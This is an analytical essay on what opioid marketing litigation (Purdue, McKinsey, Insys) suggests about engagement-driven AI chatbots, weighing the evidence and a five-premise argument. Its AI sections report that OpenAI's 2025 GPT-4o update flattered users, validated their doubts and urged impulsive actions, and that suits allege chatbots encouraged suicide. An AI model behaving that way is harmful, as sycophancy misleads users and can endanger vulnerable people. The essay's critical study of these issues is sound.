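# What Opioid Marketing Litigation Teaches About AI Products Designed for Engagement

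## The opioid cases and the argument drawn from them

Opioids are drugs, such as morphine, oxycodone and fentanyl, that relieve pain and can cause addiction. Opioid overdoses have killed more than 900,000 people in the United States since 1999, according to federal data cited in WTOP's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers* (2026). The deaths at first came mainly from prescription pills, then from heroin, and most recently from fentanyl. States, counties, cities and Native American tribes have sued the companies that made, shipped, sold or promoted the pills, alleging that deceptive marketing and careless distribution fed the epidemic. The companies turned over millions of internal documents in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must share relevant documents.

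Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are very different from opioids, but their makers also watch closely how much people use them. Families of users who died by suicide have begun to sue, and some lawyers now look to the opioid cases as a guide to what may follow.

### From approval to dissolution

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved OxyContin in December 1995. Purdue Pharma, a Connecticut company owned by members of the Sackler family, had designed the pill to release oxycodone slowly, so that patients could take it every twelve hours instead of every four to six. The FDA expected the slow release to reduce abuse because it gives no immediate rush, and because a similar morphine pill had been sold since 1987 without significant reports of misuse. That expectation proved wrong. Purdue launched OxyContin in 1996, and the number of people who admitted using it for non-medical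 purposes rose from about 400,000 in 1999 to 2.8 million in 2003.

The first federal plea came in 2007, when the Purdue Frederick Company, a Purdue affiliate, pleaded guilty to misbranding, the crime of selling a drug under false or misleading claims. It agreed that between December 1995 and June 2001 some of its supervisors and employees had promoted OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other pain medicines. The company and three executives agreed to pay $634.5 million in all, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia's *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (2007). Private suits were failing at the time. In *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc., et al*, the opinion accepting the pleas, Chief Judge James P. Jones listed a series of suits in which courts had found no proof that Purdue's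 conduct caused the plaintiff's injury.

In December 2017 the federal Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation sent 64 suits, most of them filed by counties and cities, to a single judge in Ohio for joint pretrial proceedings. The panel's order, *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*, summarises the allegations that manufacturers overstated the benefits of their opioids and played down the risks, and that distributors failed to detect, refuse and report suspicious orders. The legal claims included public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety.

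Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019 and in November 2020 pleaded guilty again, this time to three felonies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*, the company admitted that it had kept marketing opioids to more than 100 health care providers whom it had good reason to suspect of diverting the drugs into illegal use, while telling the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) that it ran an effective programme against diversion. It also admitted paying kickbacks to two doctors and a medical records company. Purdue admitted that the conspiracy against the DEA began in May 2007, the month prosecutors announced the first plea.

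The Sacklers had offered billions of dollars towards a settlement in exchange for protection from opioid suits, although none of them had filed for bankruptcy. The Supreme Court rejected the deal 5–4 in June 2024. It held that a bankruptcy plan cannot release claims against people outside the bankruptcy unless the claimants consent or Congress has specifically allowed it (Congressional Research Service, *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*, 2024). A bankruptcy judge approved a revised plan in November 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026, according to *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring* by Davis Polk, Purdue's lawyers. Purdue ceased to exist, and Knoa Pharma, a new company with a public health mission, took over its business. In the federal investigation that led to the 2020 plea, prosecutors charged the company but no employees or owners (Mulvihill, *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma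 set to dissolve after judge approves its criminal sentence*, 2026).

Purdue was one of many defendants. The others included the drugmakers Johnson & Johnson, Teva, Allergan, Endo and Mallinckrodt, and three distributors, AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson, that reportedly handled over 80 percent of the drugs at issue. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Opioid Settlement Payment Amounts* (2026) also lists settlements with the pharmacy chains Walgreens, Walmart and CVS, the consulting firm McKinsey and the advertising group Publicis. Opioid Settlement Tracker's *Global Settlement Tracker* (2026) puts all opioid settlements since 2019 at about $57.8 billion, rising to $58.58 billion once a $774 million deal with the supermarket company Albertsons is final.

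### What a chatbot company measures and adjusts

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece using patterns it has learned from a very large body of writing. The company that offers the chatbot can log when people use it and for how long. It uses these logs to compute engagement, which is how often, how long and how persistently people use the product. Typical measures are how many people open the app on a given day, how long a session lasts, and what share of new users still use the app a month later. Users also rate answers directly, for instance by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

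Preference training uses verdicts of this kind to adjust the model itself toward answers that people, or a model imitating people, rate more highly. In a common version, people first compare or score sample answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their scores. An automatic procedure then changes the chatbot's internal settings in many small steps, making answers with high predicted scores more likely and answers with low predicted scores less likely. The procedure does not account for why people liked an answer. If they liked being flattered, the chatbot learns sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests.

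An A/B test gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups is very probably due to the version. A company that compares minutes of use learns which version keeps people using the product longer, but not whether they are better off.

Both methods played a part in a failure at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In April 2025 the company released an update to its GPT-4o model and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI conceded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. A new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data was among the changes that may have contributed, according to the company's account, excerpted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The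 newsletter Interconnects reports that OpenAI's pre-release checks included A/B tests of engagement time and these ratings. Some testers had found the new model slightly "off", but good A/B results persuaded the company to launch it, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. User approval can evidently push a model in a harmful direction, but the episode does not show whether OpenAI stood to earn anything from that.

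### The argument in five premises

The comparison between the two industries is easier to test as an explicit argument:

1. A company's revenue can rise with harmful use of its product.
2. The company's own records can show this while the company carries on.
3. The company's promotion causes harm that would not otherwise occur.
4. Engagement-driven AI products share the incentive, and their makers have a means of acting on it.
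5. Outsiders who saw the right records early would be able to detect the problem.

If all five hold, someone outside an AI company should see certain of its records while the product is new, rather than after decades of litigation.

In Premise 1, harmful use means use that leaves the user or people around the user worse off, regardless of the amount or whether the user wants it. A cancer patient may benefit from taking OxyContin every day for months, while a single conversation with a chatbot might do lasting damage. The premise can be true even if nobody intended the harm. In 2010 Purdue released a version of OxyContin that was harder to abuse, and sales began to fall immediately. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations into McKinsey*, Purdue studied the decline and attributed it largely to fewer prescriptions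 for people abusing the drug and to new safeguards against unnecessary prescribing. Some of the earlier revenue had come from abuse, and this would have been true even if Purdue had never studied the decline.

But Purdue did look, and premise 2 is about what a company knows and does next. That premise depends on internal signals, which are measurements, messages or decisions inside a company that show whether it is gaining from harmful use. Purdue's study of its falling sales is one example.

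Premise 3 is a causal claim, and company documents alone cannot establish it. A firm may profit from harmful use that would have happened anyway, with a competitor's pills or with heroin. To show that promotion caused harm, researchers have to compare the harm that occurred with the harm that would have occurred without the promotion, which requires data on places or people that the promotion reached less.

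Premise 4 extends the argument to AI and has two parts, an incentive and a means. The incentive is that a company that depends on subscriptions, advertising or investors' expectations gains when people keep coming back. The means is engagement-driven design, which is choosing features, training targets or releases because they raise engagement. Companies can do this with preference training and A/B tests. One objection to the incentive part is that a subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee and chats all night uses more computing power but brings in no extra revenue, whereas Purdue earned money on every additional pill. The opioid documents can't settle this objection because it depends on how AI companies earn money and make decisions.

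Premise 5 is about timing. The Purdue settlement is to make some 30 million company documents public, thirty years after OxyContin's launch. Documents released that late are useful to historians and other plaintiffs. The premise makes the stronger claim that a small selection of them would have revealed the problem if the right people had seen them in 2000. It could be false even if the other four premises are true, for instance if the revealing records are too scattered to find or if a company can avoid creating them.

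### Who draws the comparison, and where it strains

In *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* (Bloomberg Law, April 2026), Hayden Miller, a litigation partner at Brown Rudnick, compares AI companies to opioid makers. Miller was responding to a suit against Google alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged a user's suicide. The article focuses on how fast an industry's legal position can change. In 2012, American opioid prescribing peaked at about 81 prescriptions per 100 people, courts had rejected attempts at group lawsuits, and blame fell on individual doctors. A year later, the DEA approved a record quota of oxycodone. By 2017, the suits were being consolidated in Ohio, and more than 3,000 cases followed. Many claimed public nuisance, which avoided some of the problems of proof in product liability. Purdue, Mallinckrodt, Endo, Rite Aid and Insys all filed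 for bankruptcy. Miller thinks AI companies may now feel as safe as opioid makers once did, with a friendly federal government and legal defences that look strong.

This forecast about liability supports the five premises only in part. A company can lose in court through carelessness alone, and Miller does not argue that chatbot makers profit from harm to their users or that the companies' files would prove it.

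Many others use a different comparison. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* uses the cigarette makers, and argues that they lost because plaintiffs showed they had known the risks and suppressed the evidence. Psychiatric Times (2026) uses recent verdicts against social media companies, and Miller also discusses social media alongside opioids. Social media is in some ways the closer comparison, since those companies also sell nothing physical and depend on engagement. But opioids have a real medical use. OxyContin relieved pain, just as chatbots do useful work, so the hard question in both cases is which use does harm and who is in a position to know.

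Opioids and chatbots still differ greatly. People who take opioids for a long time develop tolerance, suffer withdrawal when they stop, and can die from a single overdose. A chatbot has no such pharmacological effects, and dependence on one, where it occurs, is a pattern of behaviour that is much harder to define and measure.

A doctor also stands between the drug maker and the patient. Purdue relied on this in 2007 when it argued that a negligent prescription, or a patient who deceived a doctor, would break the chain of causation. In one of the suits that Jones cited, the prescribing doctor had testified that a different warning would not have changed the decision to prescribe. Nobody stands between a chatbot and its user in this way, so the company lacks that defence and the user has no such safeguard. Purdue also had to persuade doctors, largely through sales visits, whereas a chatbot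 company can influence users directly by changing the product for millions of people overnight.

Chatbots also produce speech, which American law protects in ways it does not protect pills. AI companies can invoke the First Amendment and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post. The Next Web considers Section 230 a poor fit for chatbots because their words come from the company's own model.

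A less obvious difference affects premise 5. Federal law required opioid makers and distributors to guard against diversion, so they had reason to collect evidence of misuse. Chatbot companies started out without a comparable duty, and a company that never looks for harmful use will have little evidence of it to hand over.

### Admission, finding, allegation

Much of the evidence about both industries comes from court papers, which differ greatly in weight. They include admissions that defendants made, findings that courts or juries reached, and allegations that are only plaintiffs' claims.

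In the 2007 case, Purdue Frederick agreed that the account of its false marketing was true, so that account is an admission. Its three executives pleaded guilty only as responsible corporate officers, which requires no proof of personal knowledge, and they did not admit knowing about the false claims. The pleas therefore support saying that the company misled health care providers, but not that these executives knew.

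The same document often contains both admissions and allegations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Global Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations*, from October 2020, describes a doctor known to patients as "the Candyman", whom Purdue's sales representatives met more than 300 times. That detail is part of the civil settlement, and the department says the civil claims are "allegations only" except where Purdue admitted the same facts in its criminal plea.

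One party may also admit its part in events while another's part is still only alleged. The same announcement alleges that members of the Sackler family approved "Evolve to Excellence", a campaign begun in 2013 that aimed sales visits at extremely heavy prescribers. McKinsey had advised Purdue on the campaign, and in 2024 it agreed to the facts underlying the criminal charges against it, as McKinsey (2024) announced. McKinsey could not concede facts on the family's behalf, so the claim about the family remains an allegation.

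Findings are rare because most defendants settle before a verdict. In March 2026, for example, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube and awarded $6 million. A higher court can still overturn such a finding.

A settlement by itself belongs to none of these grades. In February 2022 the three big distributors and Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay $26 billion, then the largest opioid settlement with the drug industry (Mann, 2022, *4 U.S. drug distributors agree to pay $26B opioid settlement*). None of the four acknowledged wrongdoing, according to the legal information site Enjuris. The sum shows what the companies would pay to end the suits, but it is much weaker evidence of what they did. Internal documents need similar care. Even when no one disputes that an email is genuine, the plaintiff's reading of it is still an allegation, and a complaint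 may quote only the worst line of a long exchange.

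## What opioid companies' records show about their incentives and knowledge

Purdue earned more from OxyContin patients who took stronger tablets and stayed on the drug longer. In 2009 the 80-milligram tablet, the strongest on sale, brought in 40 percent of the drug's revenue. A patient who took one every twelve hours got the equivalent of 240 milligrams of morphine a day. Washington State required a referral to a pain specialist above 120 milligrams. The revenue share and the Washington rule appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Statement of Facts*, which sets out the facts McKinsey conceded in December 2024.

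Premise 1 requires revenue from use that did harm, and the best evidence of that is Purdue's study of its falling sales. Revenue that rises with the dose is not enough on its own, because some patients in severe pain need a high dose, and Purdue earned as much from them as from anyone else on the same dose.

### The fall in sales after 2010

Users could crush the original tablet and snort or inject a twelve-hour dose at once. The 2010 version made this harder but gave the same drug to patients who swallowed it whole, so the switch worked almost like an experiment. If sales dropped sharply, much of the drop would probably come from people who had been abusing the original tablet.

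Sales did drop, most steeply among prescribers Purdue had already put on a list known as Region Zero. Purdue considered these prescribers likely sources of abuse or diversion, and its sales representatives were not supposed to visit them. According to McKinsey's agreed statement, Purdue's study found that OxyContin prescriptions from Region Zero fell by 86 percent. Declines were also steeper for the stronger tablets and for patients who paid cash, as one would expect if many buyers had wanted the drug to abuse or resell. Region Zero accounted for about 40 percent of the total decline, and the rest came from prescribers whom representatives could still visit.

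The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement with Purdue Pharma L.P.* (2020) includes a four-page schedule of Purdue's admissions and a 42-page addendum of the government's civil allegations. The sum at stake appears in the addendum, where the government alleges that a June 2011 board presentation cut the forecast for OxyContin sales from $3.9 billion to $2.8 billion.

Some of the $1.1 billion revenue shortfall had other causes. Generic versions had been taking market share before the switch, and pharmacies and police were making suspicious prescriptions harder to fill. But Purdue's own analysis leaves little doubt that a large part of its earlier revenue came from harmful use.

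### Bonuses, visits and savings cards

To decide which doctors its representatives should visit, a practice drug companies call detailing, Purdue ranked prescribers into ten groups, or deciles, that each wrote the same total number of prescriptions. A Purdue table for the first seven months of 2013, reproduced in the civil addendum, lists about 350 prescribers in the top decile, who each wrote roughly 250 prescriptions a month, and nearly 100,000 in the bottom decile, who averaged fewer than one.

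Representatives with sales targets had the most to gain from the top of this table. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Purdue tied bonuses to the volume of OxyContin prescriptions from the doctors each representative visited, and that managers put representatives who missed their goals on improvement plans. According to McKinsey's agreed statement, over 62 percent of representatives earned a bonus of $11,000 or more in the first three months of 2014. In a covering letter, a sales director credited better "customer targeting" and more frequent visits.

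Purdue had measured how sales visits affected prescribing. According to the addendum, an executive reported in September 2011 that high-volume prescribers wrote 23 to 28 percent fewer OxyContin prescriptions when the visits stopped. Later analyses found that the heaviest prescribers were also the most responsive to visits.

A bonus based on sales volume pays the same for a prescription that relieves a cancer patient and for one that supplies a dealer, so sales representatives had a reason to pursue harmful sales without being told to. The bonus also discouraged them from reporting suspicious doctors, which Purdue relied on them to do, because a representative who reported a heavy prescriber risked losing a good customer.

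Purdue also encouraged higher doses and longer treatment. McKinsey has admitted that in November 2009 it recommended that representatives emphasise the "broad ranges of doses" available, and that it wanted some doctors to prescribe opioids to patients who were not yet taking them. It also admitted estimating that its new sales and marketing steps would bring in an extra $200 million to $400 million. The addendum alleges that representatives used a script to tell doctors that 57 percent of patients who started on certain extended-release opioids, which release a large dose slowly, had stopped by day 35. The representatives allegedly suggested that too low a dose might be the reason and that Purdue could help with raising it. If a doctor asked about the safety of high doses, they allegedly answered that OxyContin "does not have a ceiling dose".

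Raising a dose until it controls the pain is normal medicine, and a doctor might have heard much the same advice from a colleague. But unlike a colleague, an opioid company earned more when the patient moved up to a stronger tablet.

Price can also make a patient stop taking a drug. In its plea, Purdue admitted instructing representatives to hand out savings cards, which reduced what patients paid for a prescription. Purdue redeemed more than 2.9 million of them for OxyContin between August 2013 and 2019. The cards must have helped some people afford a drug they needed, but they also removed one of the few ordinary reasons to ask whether to continue.

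Other companies also rewarded volume. The drugmaker Mallinckrodt paid commissions for signing up prescribers and securing refills, according to archivists' summaries in the Opioid Industry Documents Archive's *Index of OIDA Research Guides* (2024). At the pharmacy chain Walgreens, store managers gave bonuses to pharmacists who filled more prescriptions, according to a student researcher interviewed by Buller. When one pharmacist questioned the quantities of opioids her store was dispensing, a corporate employee replied that she was "not the C2 police" (C2 is shorthand for tightly controlled drugs).

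### McKinsey and "Evolve to Excellence"

On 15 April 2012 a member of the Sackler family emailed a Purdue executive about the "sudden decline" in OxyContin sales and asked what the company was doing "to identify corrective actions". McKinsey's agreed facts include the email but not the sender's name. The government alleges that the sender was Richard Sackler, and that an executive who forwarded the message attributed the decline to the reformulation and wrote, "I'm not sure how to proceed with him."

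Purdue was still under a corporate integrity agreement, a set of restrictions on its marketing that followed the 2007 plea. Four days after the email, McKinsey proposed a study of OxyContin "opportunities". A revised draft of the proposal included finding out what new options Purdue would have when the agreement expired. Later drafts omitted that line. The agreement ended in January 2013, and Purdue hired McKinsey for the work in May.

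The consultants reported that prescribers who received no sales visits accounted for 75 percent of the decline in prescriptions, and concluded that better-targeted visits would reverse it. That inference was shaky, since the unvisited group may well have included Region Zero doctors whose prescriptions had fallen because the new pill was harder to abuse.

McKinsey scored prescribers on their existing OxyContin volume, willingness to switch brands, specialty and other factors. Under its plan, sales representatives would focus on the highest scorers and have less freedom to depart from the list. Some of these "High Value Prescribers" wrote 25 times as many OxyContin prescriptions as comparable colleagues. McKinsey estimated the opportunity at more than $200 million in a single year. In the pitch to Purdue, a senior partner changed "energize" to "turbocharge". Purdue adopted several elements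 of the plan as "Evolve to Excellence". The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Purdue told representatives to call on the heaviest prescribers at least 24 times a year.

In 2010 and 2011, McKinsey worked on a project to help Purdue predict and prevent abuse. It used a commercial database of prescriptions to identify the heaviest prescribers, treating very heavy prescribing as a warning sign. One consultant told Purdue that a few doctors wrote a high proportion of the total, some of them "for unclear reasons". McKinsey later used the same database to choose sales targets for Evolve to Excellence, including very heavy prescribers.

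The plan also dealt with pharmacies that had become reluctant to fill prescriptions. One chain flagged orders of 120 pills or more, and customers who lived far away or paid without insurance. McKinsey has since admitted that these were recognised signs of diversion. In 2013, McKinsey treated the chain's rules as a problem of patient "access", and advised Purdue to approach the chain's senior managers and explore sending OxyContin to patients by mail. A later document suggested that any mail service should verify that prescriptions and patients were legitimate.

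Evolve to Excellence slowed the fall in sales. Purdue paid McKinsey $7.45 million for it, out of about $93.5 million for 75 projects between 2004 and 2019. In the most damaging sentence of the agreed statement, McKinsey conceded that focusing visits on these prescribers led to prescriptions that were unsafe, medically unnecessary and often diverted. This is an admission that a plan to raise revenue worked partly through harmful use, although it comes from Purdue's adviser and not from Purdue.

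In 2017, McKinsey also put a dollar figure on OxyContin's harm. Insurers were threatening to stop covering the drug, so McKinsey suggested that Purdue pay them a rebate, $7,000 in one version, for each customer who overdosed or developed an opioid disorder on it. McKinsey estimated that the rebates would total $52.8 million to $123 million for the seven largest accounts. Purdue never adopted the idea. The rebate would have charged Purdue for some of the harm, which would have worked against the incentive that McKinsey's other sales advice served.

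### Insys, the extreme case

Insys Therapeutics sold Subsys, a fentanyl spray approved for cancer patients whose pain broke through their regular opioids. According to the Opioid Industry Documents Archive, the company depended on a small number of prescribers, known as "whales", for much of its sales. It identified them using data from an FDA programme meant to limit the drug's risks. Its representatives pressed doctors for new prescriptions and higher doses, and an in-house unit helped evade insurers' rules on who could have the drug. Insys also paid doctors as speakers and tied the payments directly to continued prescribing.

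In May 2019 a federal jury in Boston convicted the founder of Insys Therapeutics, John Kapoor, and four other former executives of racketeering conspiracy. They had bribed doctors to prescribe Subsys and deceived insurers into paying for it. The judge later set aside part of the verdict but left the convictions in place, and sentenced Kapoor to five and a half years in prison. This is one of the few opioid cases in which a jury made findings about individual executives after hearing both sides.

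In 2020, Purdue admitted paying kickbacks to two doctors, partly as speaking fees, and to the medical records company Practice Fusion. The government also alleged that Purdue paid about $475,000 to Medicare's highest-volume OxyContin prescriber, whom Purdue's staff considered "not a strong speaker or presenter". Another heavy prescriber allegedly warned that if the speaking assignments stopped, "the love may be lost".

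Insys shows the incentive clearly, but it is poor evidence about ordinary companies because its executives committed fraud that a law-abiding competitor would not have copied. Purdue's sales system is the better test of premise 1 because it relied on volume bonuses and ranked call lists, which are legal and common.

### What reached Purdue's managers

Purdue had reason to doubt its claims about OxyContin from the start. In the agreed facts for its 2007 plea, reproduced in *Purdue settlement* (2026), the company accepted that it had no clinical studies showing the drug to be less addictive or less open to abuse than other pain medicines. Its market research found that the drug's "biggest negative" was its abuse potential, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia. Doctors, the media and Purdue's own sales force also raised warnings (KFF Health News' *Purdue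 Pharma, Executives Plead Guilty to Misbranding OxyContin, Fined $634.5M*). Yet the company trained representatives to tell doctors that OxyContin caused no euphoria and was less addictive than immediate-release opioids. Representatives also misrepresented how hard it was to extract oxycodone from the tablet (The Pharma Letter's *Purdue pleads guilty to OxyContin charge*).

In 2002 Purdue set up a formal system for reporting warning signs about doctors, later called the Abuse and Diversion Detection Program. Sales representatives had to file a report if they saw signs such as long queues of patients, very brief examinations or people travelling far to a clinic. Senior staff then reviewed the report, the doctor's prescribing history and the notes from earlier sales visits, and decided whether visits should continue. If they decided to stop, the doctor went on the Region Zero list. Purdue described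 this procedure in the admitted part of its plea agreement.

The civil allegations show how it could fail. They follow three doctors in detail:

| Doctor | What reached Purdue | What Purdue allegedly did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor-1, "the Candyman" | At least three reports from 2009 to 2011, one passing on a pharmacist's complaints about abuse and diversion | Stopped visits in August 2010, resumed them in October 2011 and continued until 2018 |
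| Doctor-2 | A 2003 query about prescribing at twice the volume of anyone else in the decile; later reports of an investigation; a state medical board complaint in 2013 | Stopped visits in April 2013, resumed them in March 2015 and made 117 more |
| Doctor-3, at one time Medicare's highest-volume opioid prescriber | At least five reports in little more than a year | Listed the doctor only after he lost his medical licence in 2013 |

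McKinsey's admissions include a similar case. Ten prescribers at one pain clinic wrote almost 29,000 prescriptions for extended-release opioids, more than the 1,261 prescribers at a university-affiliated teaching hospital wrote in the same period. Purdue had received several reports about the clinic's owner before it put him on the Region Zero list in November 2014. Its representatives kept visiting his colleagues, at least 1,500 times by May 2018. In May 2016 a Purdue district manager reported that the practice was writing over 8,000 opioid prescriptions a week, "much of it our products". A month later McKinsey gave Purdue a presentation that ranked the clinic among the top targets. The owner had been under federal indictment since April. He later pleaded guilty and received 70 months in prison.

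An internal rule at Purdue helped keep doctors whom staff had reported as suspicious on the call lists. In February 2014, a district manager in South Florida complained that 10 to 15 percent of her team's assigned targets were not viable, in some cases because staff had already reported them. Purdue's management explained that reported doctors stayed on the list until the legal department decided to place them in Region Zero.

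Each year the DEA set a quota for how much oxycodone manufacturers could make, based partly on the companies' own figures for legitimate prescriptions. Purdue had stopped visiting Region Zero doctors because of its suspicions about them. It admitted that it still presented its sales to the DEA as medical use, without disclosing that those doctors had written over 1.4 million of the OxyContin prescriptions.

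### Being told, knowing and not looking

Lawsuits often conflate being told of a problem, knowing of it, and not looking for it. A company has been told when a report of the problem reaches someone who could act on it. It knows when the people in charge have accepted that the problem exists, which their decisions or words can show. It is not looking when it could find out whether there is a problem but doesn't try.

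The Region Zero list is better evidence of what Purdue knew than the pharmacist's complaint it received about the Candyman in October 2009. The complaint might have been mistaken or spiteful, and a responsible company would check before acting on it, but a doctor appeared on the list only after Purdue's own staff had judged the risk of diversion to be real. The company therefore knew, in the sense premise 2 requires, when it passed those doctors' prescriptions to the DEA as legitimate. Purdue confirmed this in its plea, admitting that it "knowingly and intentionally" conspired to defraud the agency and to help prescribers dispense drugs without a legitimate medical purpose.

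It is harder to establish that a company avoided looking for problems. The planned third phase of McKinsey's project on preventing abuse would have produced much more detailed data. Purdue shelved it in March 2012, a month before the email about "corrective actions". The sequence looks bad, but the agreed statement also mentions trouble getting the prescriber data McKinsey needed, and some executives seem to have wanted to continue. In a stronger claim that remains an allegation, the U.S. Department of Justice says Purdue trained representatives to report only clear cases and reviewed only a fraction of the many suspicious prescribers its data analyses flagged.

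The law does not always require a distinction between what a company knew and what it should have known. In the 2020 criminal charge, the U.S. Department of Justice accused Purdue of marketing to prescribers it "knew or had good reason to believe" were diverting drugs, a phrase that covers both.

It also matters who knew. The sales department could see how much each doctor prescribed, and the legal department decided which reports to act on. McKinsey identified the pain clinic as a top customer, perhaps without knowing that Purdue had put the clinic's owner on Region Zero. A company can have all the facts while few of its employees have seen them together. That helps explain how the 2020 plea could establish Purdue's knowledge without settling what any particular Purdue executive or owner knew.

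### How companies explained the signs away

Many people in the industry had been taught that addiction was rare, so they did not think they were ignoring it. The claim drew much of its authority from a one-paragraph letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. Among 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one narcotic, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction in people with no history of it. They did not report how long the treatment lasted or what happened after the patients went home, so doctors could learn very little from the letter about people taking strong opioids at home for months.

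Leung and colleagues, writing in the same journal in 2017, found 608 publications that cited the letter. About 72 percent used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and about 81 percent failed to mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital.

A Canadian OxyContin advertisement for doctors from 2000, quoted in Dalhousie University's *Facts supporting call for a criminal investigation of Purdue Pharma in Canada*, included the similar claim that drug abuse was "not a problem" in pain patients for whom an opioid was "appropriately indicated". The qualification makes the claim hard to refute, because if a patient abuses the drug, one can always reply that the prescription was inappropriate.

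The concept of pseudoaddiction turned the symptoms of addiction into a reason to prescribe more opioids. David Weissman and David Haddox introduced the term in 1989, in a report on a single teenager with leukaemia. The patient's demands for medicine had looked like addiction to the staff, but Weissman and Haddox attributed them to untreated pain. Haddox later became an executive at Purdue. Cephalon, a maker of fentanyl products, taught its representatives about pseudoaddiction, according to the Opioid Industry Documents Archive, whose archivists call the concept unsubstantiated.

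The idea of pseudoaddiction has some basis, since people in severe pain do watch the clock and plead for the next dose. But the proposed test, giving more of the drug and seeing whether the behaviour stops, cannot distinguish pseudoaddiction from addiction, because a larger dose will also calm an addicted patient for a while. A representative who believed in pseudoaddiction could hear that a patient was running out of pills early and conclude in good faith that the dose was too low, so a warning sign of addiction could lead to a sale.

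In June 2013, after a pharmacist said of OxyContin that "it is the one everyone abuses", a McKinsey consultant attributed the remark to "a lack of market education" and wondered whether Purdue had done enough to correct that impression. A pharmacy chain had by then stopped stocking the drug at all but one location. A few weeks later, another consultant returned from a day of sales visits and noted that a pharmacist had a gun and was shaking, and that abuse was "definitely a huge issue". McKinsey gave its presentation on turbocharging sales in August.

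### The case for the companies

OxyContin was a legal drug throughout, and many people needed it. Hanna Yakubi, who studied the industry's documents as a pharmacy student and now treats cancer patients, told Buller that her team uses opioids a lot, "but we use them appropriately". Purdue's decile table also supports the point, since it shows that most OxyContin prescribers wrote very few prescriptions and doesn't suggest that they were doing anything wrong.

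The FDA also shares responsibility for the early claims about safety. Congressional investigators at the General Accounting Office examined Purdue's marketing in 2003 and noted that the claim of low abuse liability was based on the original FDA-approved label. This is a fair defence of some of what sales representatives said before the label changed in 2001, but not of the claim that OxyContin was less addictive than other pain medicines. Purdue had no studies to support that claim, and its application to the FDA didn't support it either.

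Doctors made the prescribing decisions, as Purdue could also argue in its defence, and some of them were criminals who deceived everyone. But Purdue spent heavily on sales visits to doctors because the visits changed those decisions, and its own estimates showed by how much. The DEA's approval of ever larger oxycodone quotas is also a weak defence, because the agency relied in part on sales figures from which Purdue had left out what it knew about Region Zero.

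The reformulation is the hardest fact to reconcile with the view that Purdue simply pursued harmful use. The company withdrew a product that abusers preferred and lost a great deal of revenue. Public health officials wanted pills that were harder to abuse, and in 2013 the attorneys general of 48 states urged the FDA to encourage more of them. Purdue also had a commercial motive, since the new version extended its patent protection and kept out cheaper generics. These motives are hard to separate. Purdue's effort to recover the lost sales counts more heavily against it, because the company had itself linked those sales to abuse.

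Purdue has accepted more of this account than its owners have. In a 2020 statement, Purdue Pharma took responsibility for specified misconduct. Members of the Sackler family denied both criminal and civil culpability, as The Nation Thailand's *Purdue Pharma agrees to plead guilty to federal criminal charges* reported, although the family agreed to pay $225 million to settle the federal civil claims. McKinsey paid $650 million, apologised and said it should have appreciated the harm opioids were causing. In its civil settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice, the firm admitted the underlying facts, but the claim that it knowingly caused false claims to federal health programmes remained an allegation.

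### What litigation documents can mislead about

Lawyers choose exhibits to win cases, and the most memorable ones are not always the most informative. Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health's *Documenting Pharma's Role in the Opioid Crisis* opens with an email that a district manager sent to a pharmaceutical sales team at 3:37 one morning in 2011, urging them to emulate Napoleon's Imperial Guard. A jury would remember the email, but it shows only that the manager was enthusiastic. Tables of prescriptions by decile and dose are much better evidence of the companies' incentives and knowledge.

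Even official summaries can overstate what a document shows. In the civil addendum, the government alleges that the top three deciles made up 1.5 percent of opioid prescribers and wrote 80 percent of OxyContin prescriptions. In the table on the next page, the top three deciles contain about 1.5 percent of prescribers but account for only 30 percent of prescriptions, because each decile represents a tenth of all prescriptions. The higher figure seems to come from an executive's estimate in 2010 and may rest on a different ranking. The McKinsey statement also overstates its source, though to a lesser degree. It reports that the General Accounting Office found Purdue's marketing "exacerbated" abuse and diversion, but in the passage it quotes, the office wrote only that the company's efforts "may have contributed".

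Admissions are more reliable than allegations, but they are also negotiated. A company may concede a fact because a trial would cost more, and the government may leave out facts that complicate its account. Dorie Apollonio, a professor of clinical pharmacy who supervised some of the first studies of these documents, told Buller that she would be "cautious using opioid industry documents exclusively". The documents give only the industry's side and contain little about the patients who did well. Caleb Alexander, who leads the Johns Hopkins half of the public archive that holds many of them, has also been an expert witness for plaintiffs. His role in litigation is a reason to check how researchers selected the documents, though it does not make them less genuine.

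Companies can also keep evidence out of their records or delete it. In May 2017 a McKinsey consultant explained by text message why some slides should not be emailed to Purdue: "These guys will be deposed." The following year Martin Elling, then a senior partner, suggested talking to the firm's risk committee about whether to do anything beyond "eliminating all our documents and emails". He later emailed himself a reminder to delete old Purdue files from his laptop. Investigators found that he had removed a folder of more than 100 items, some from before the 2007 pleas. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Elling had agreed to plead guilty.

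## How a paid alert in medical records software promoted opioids

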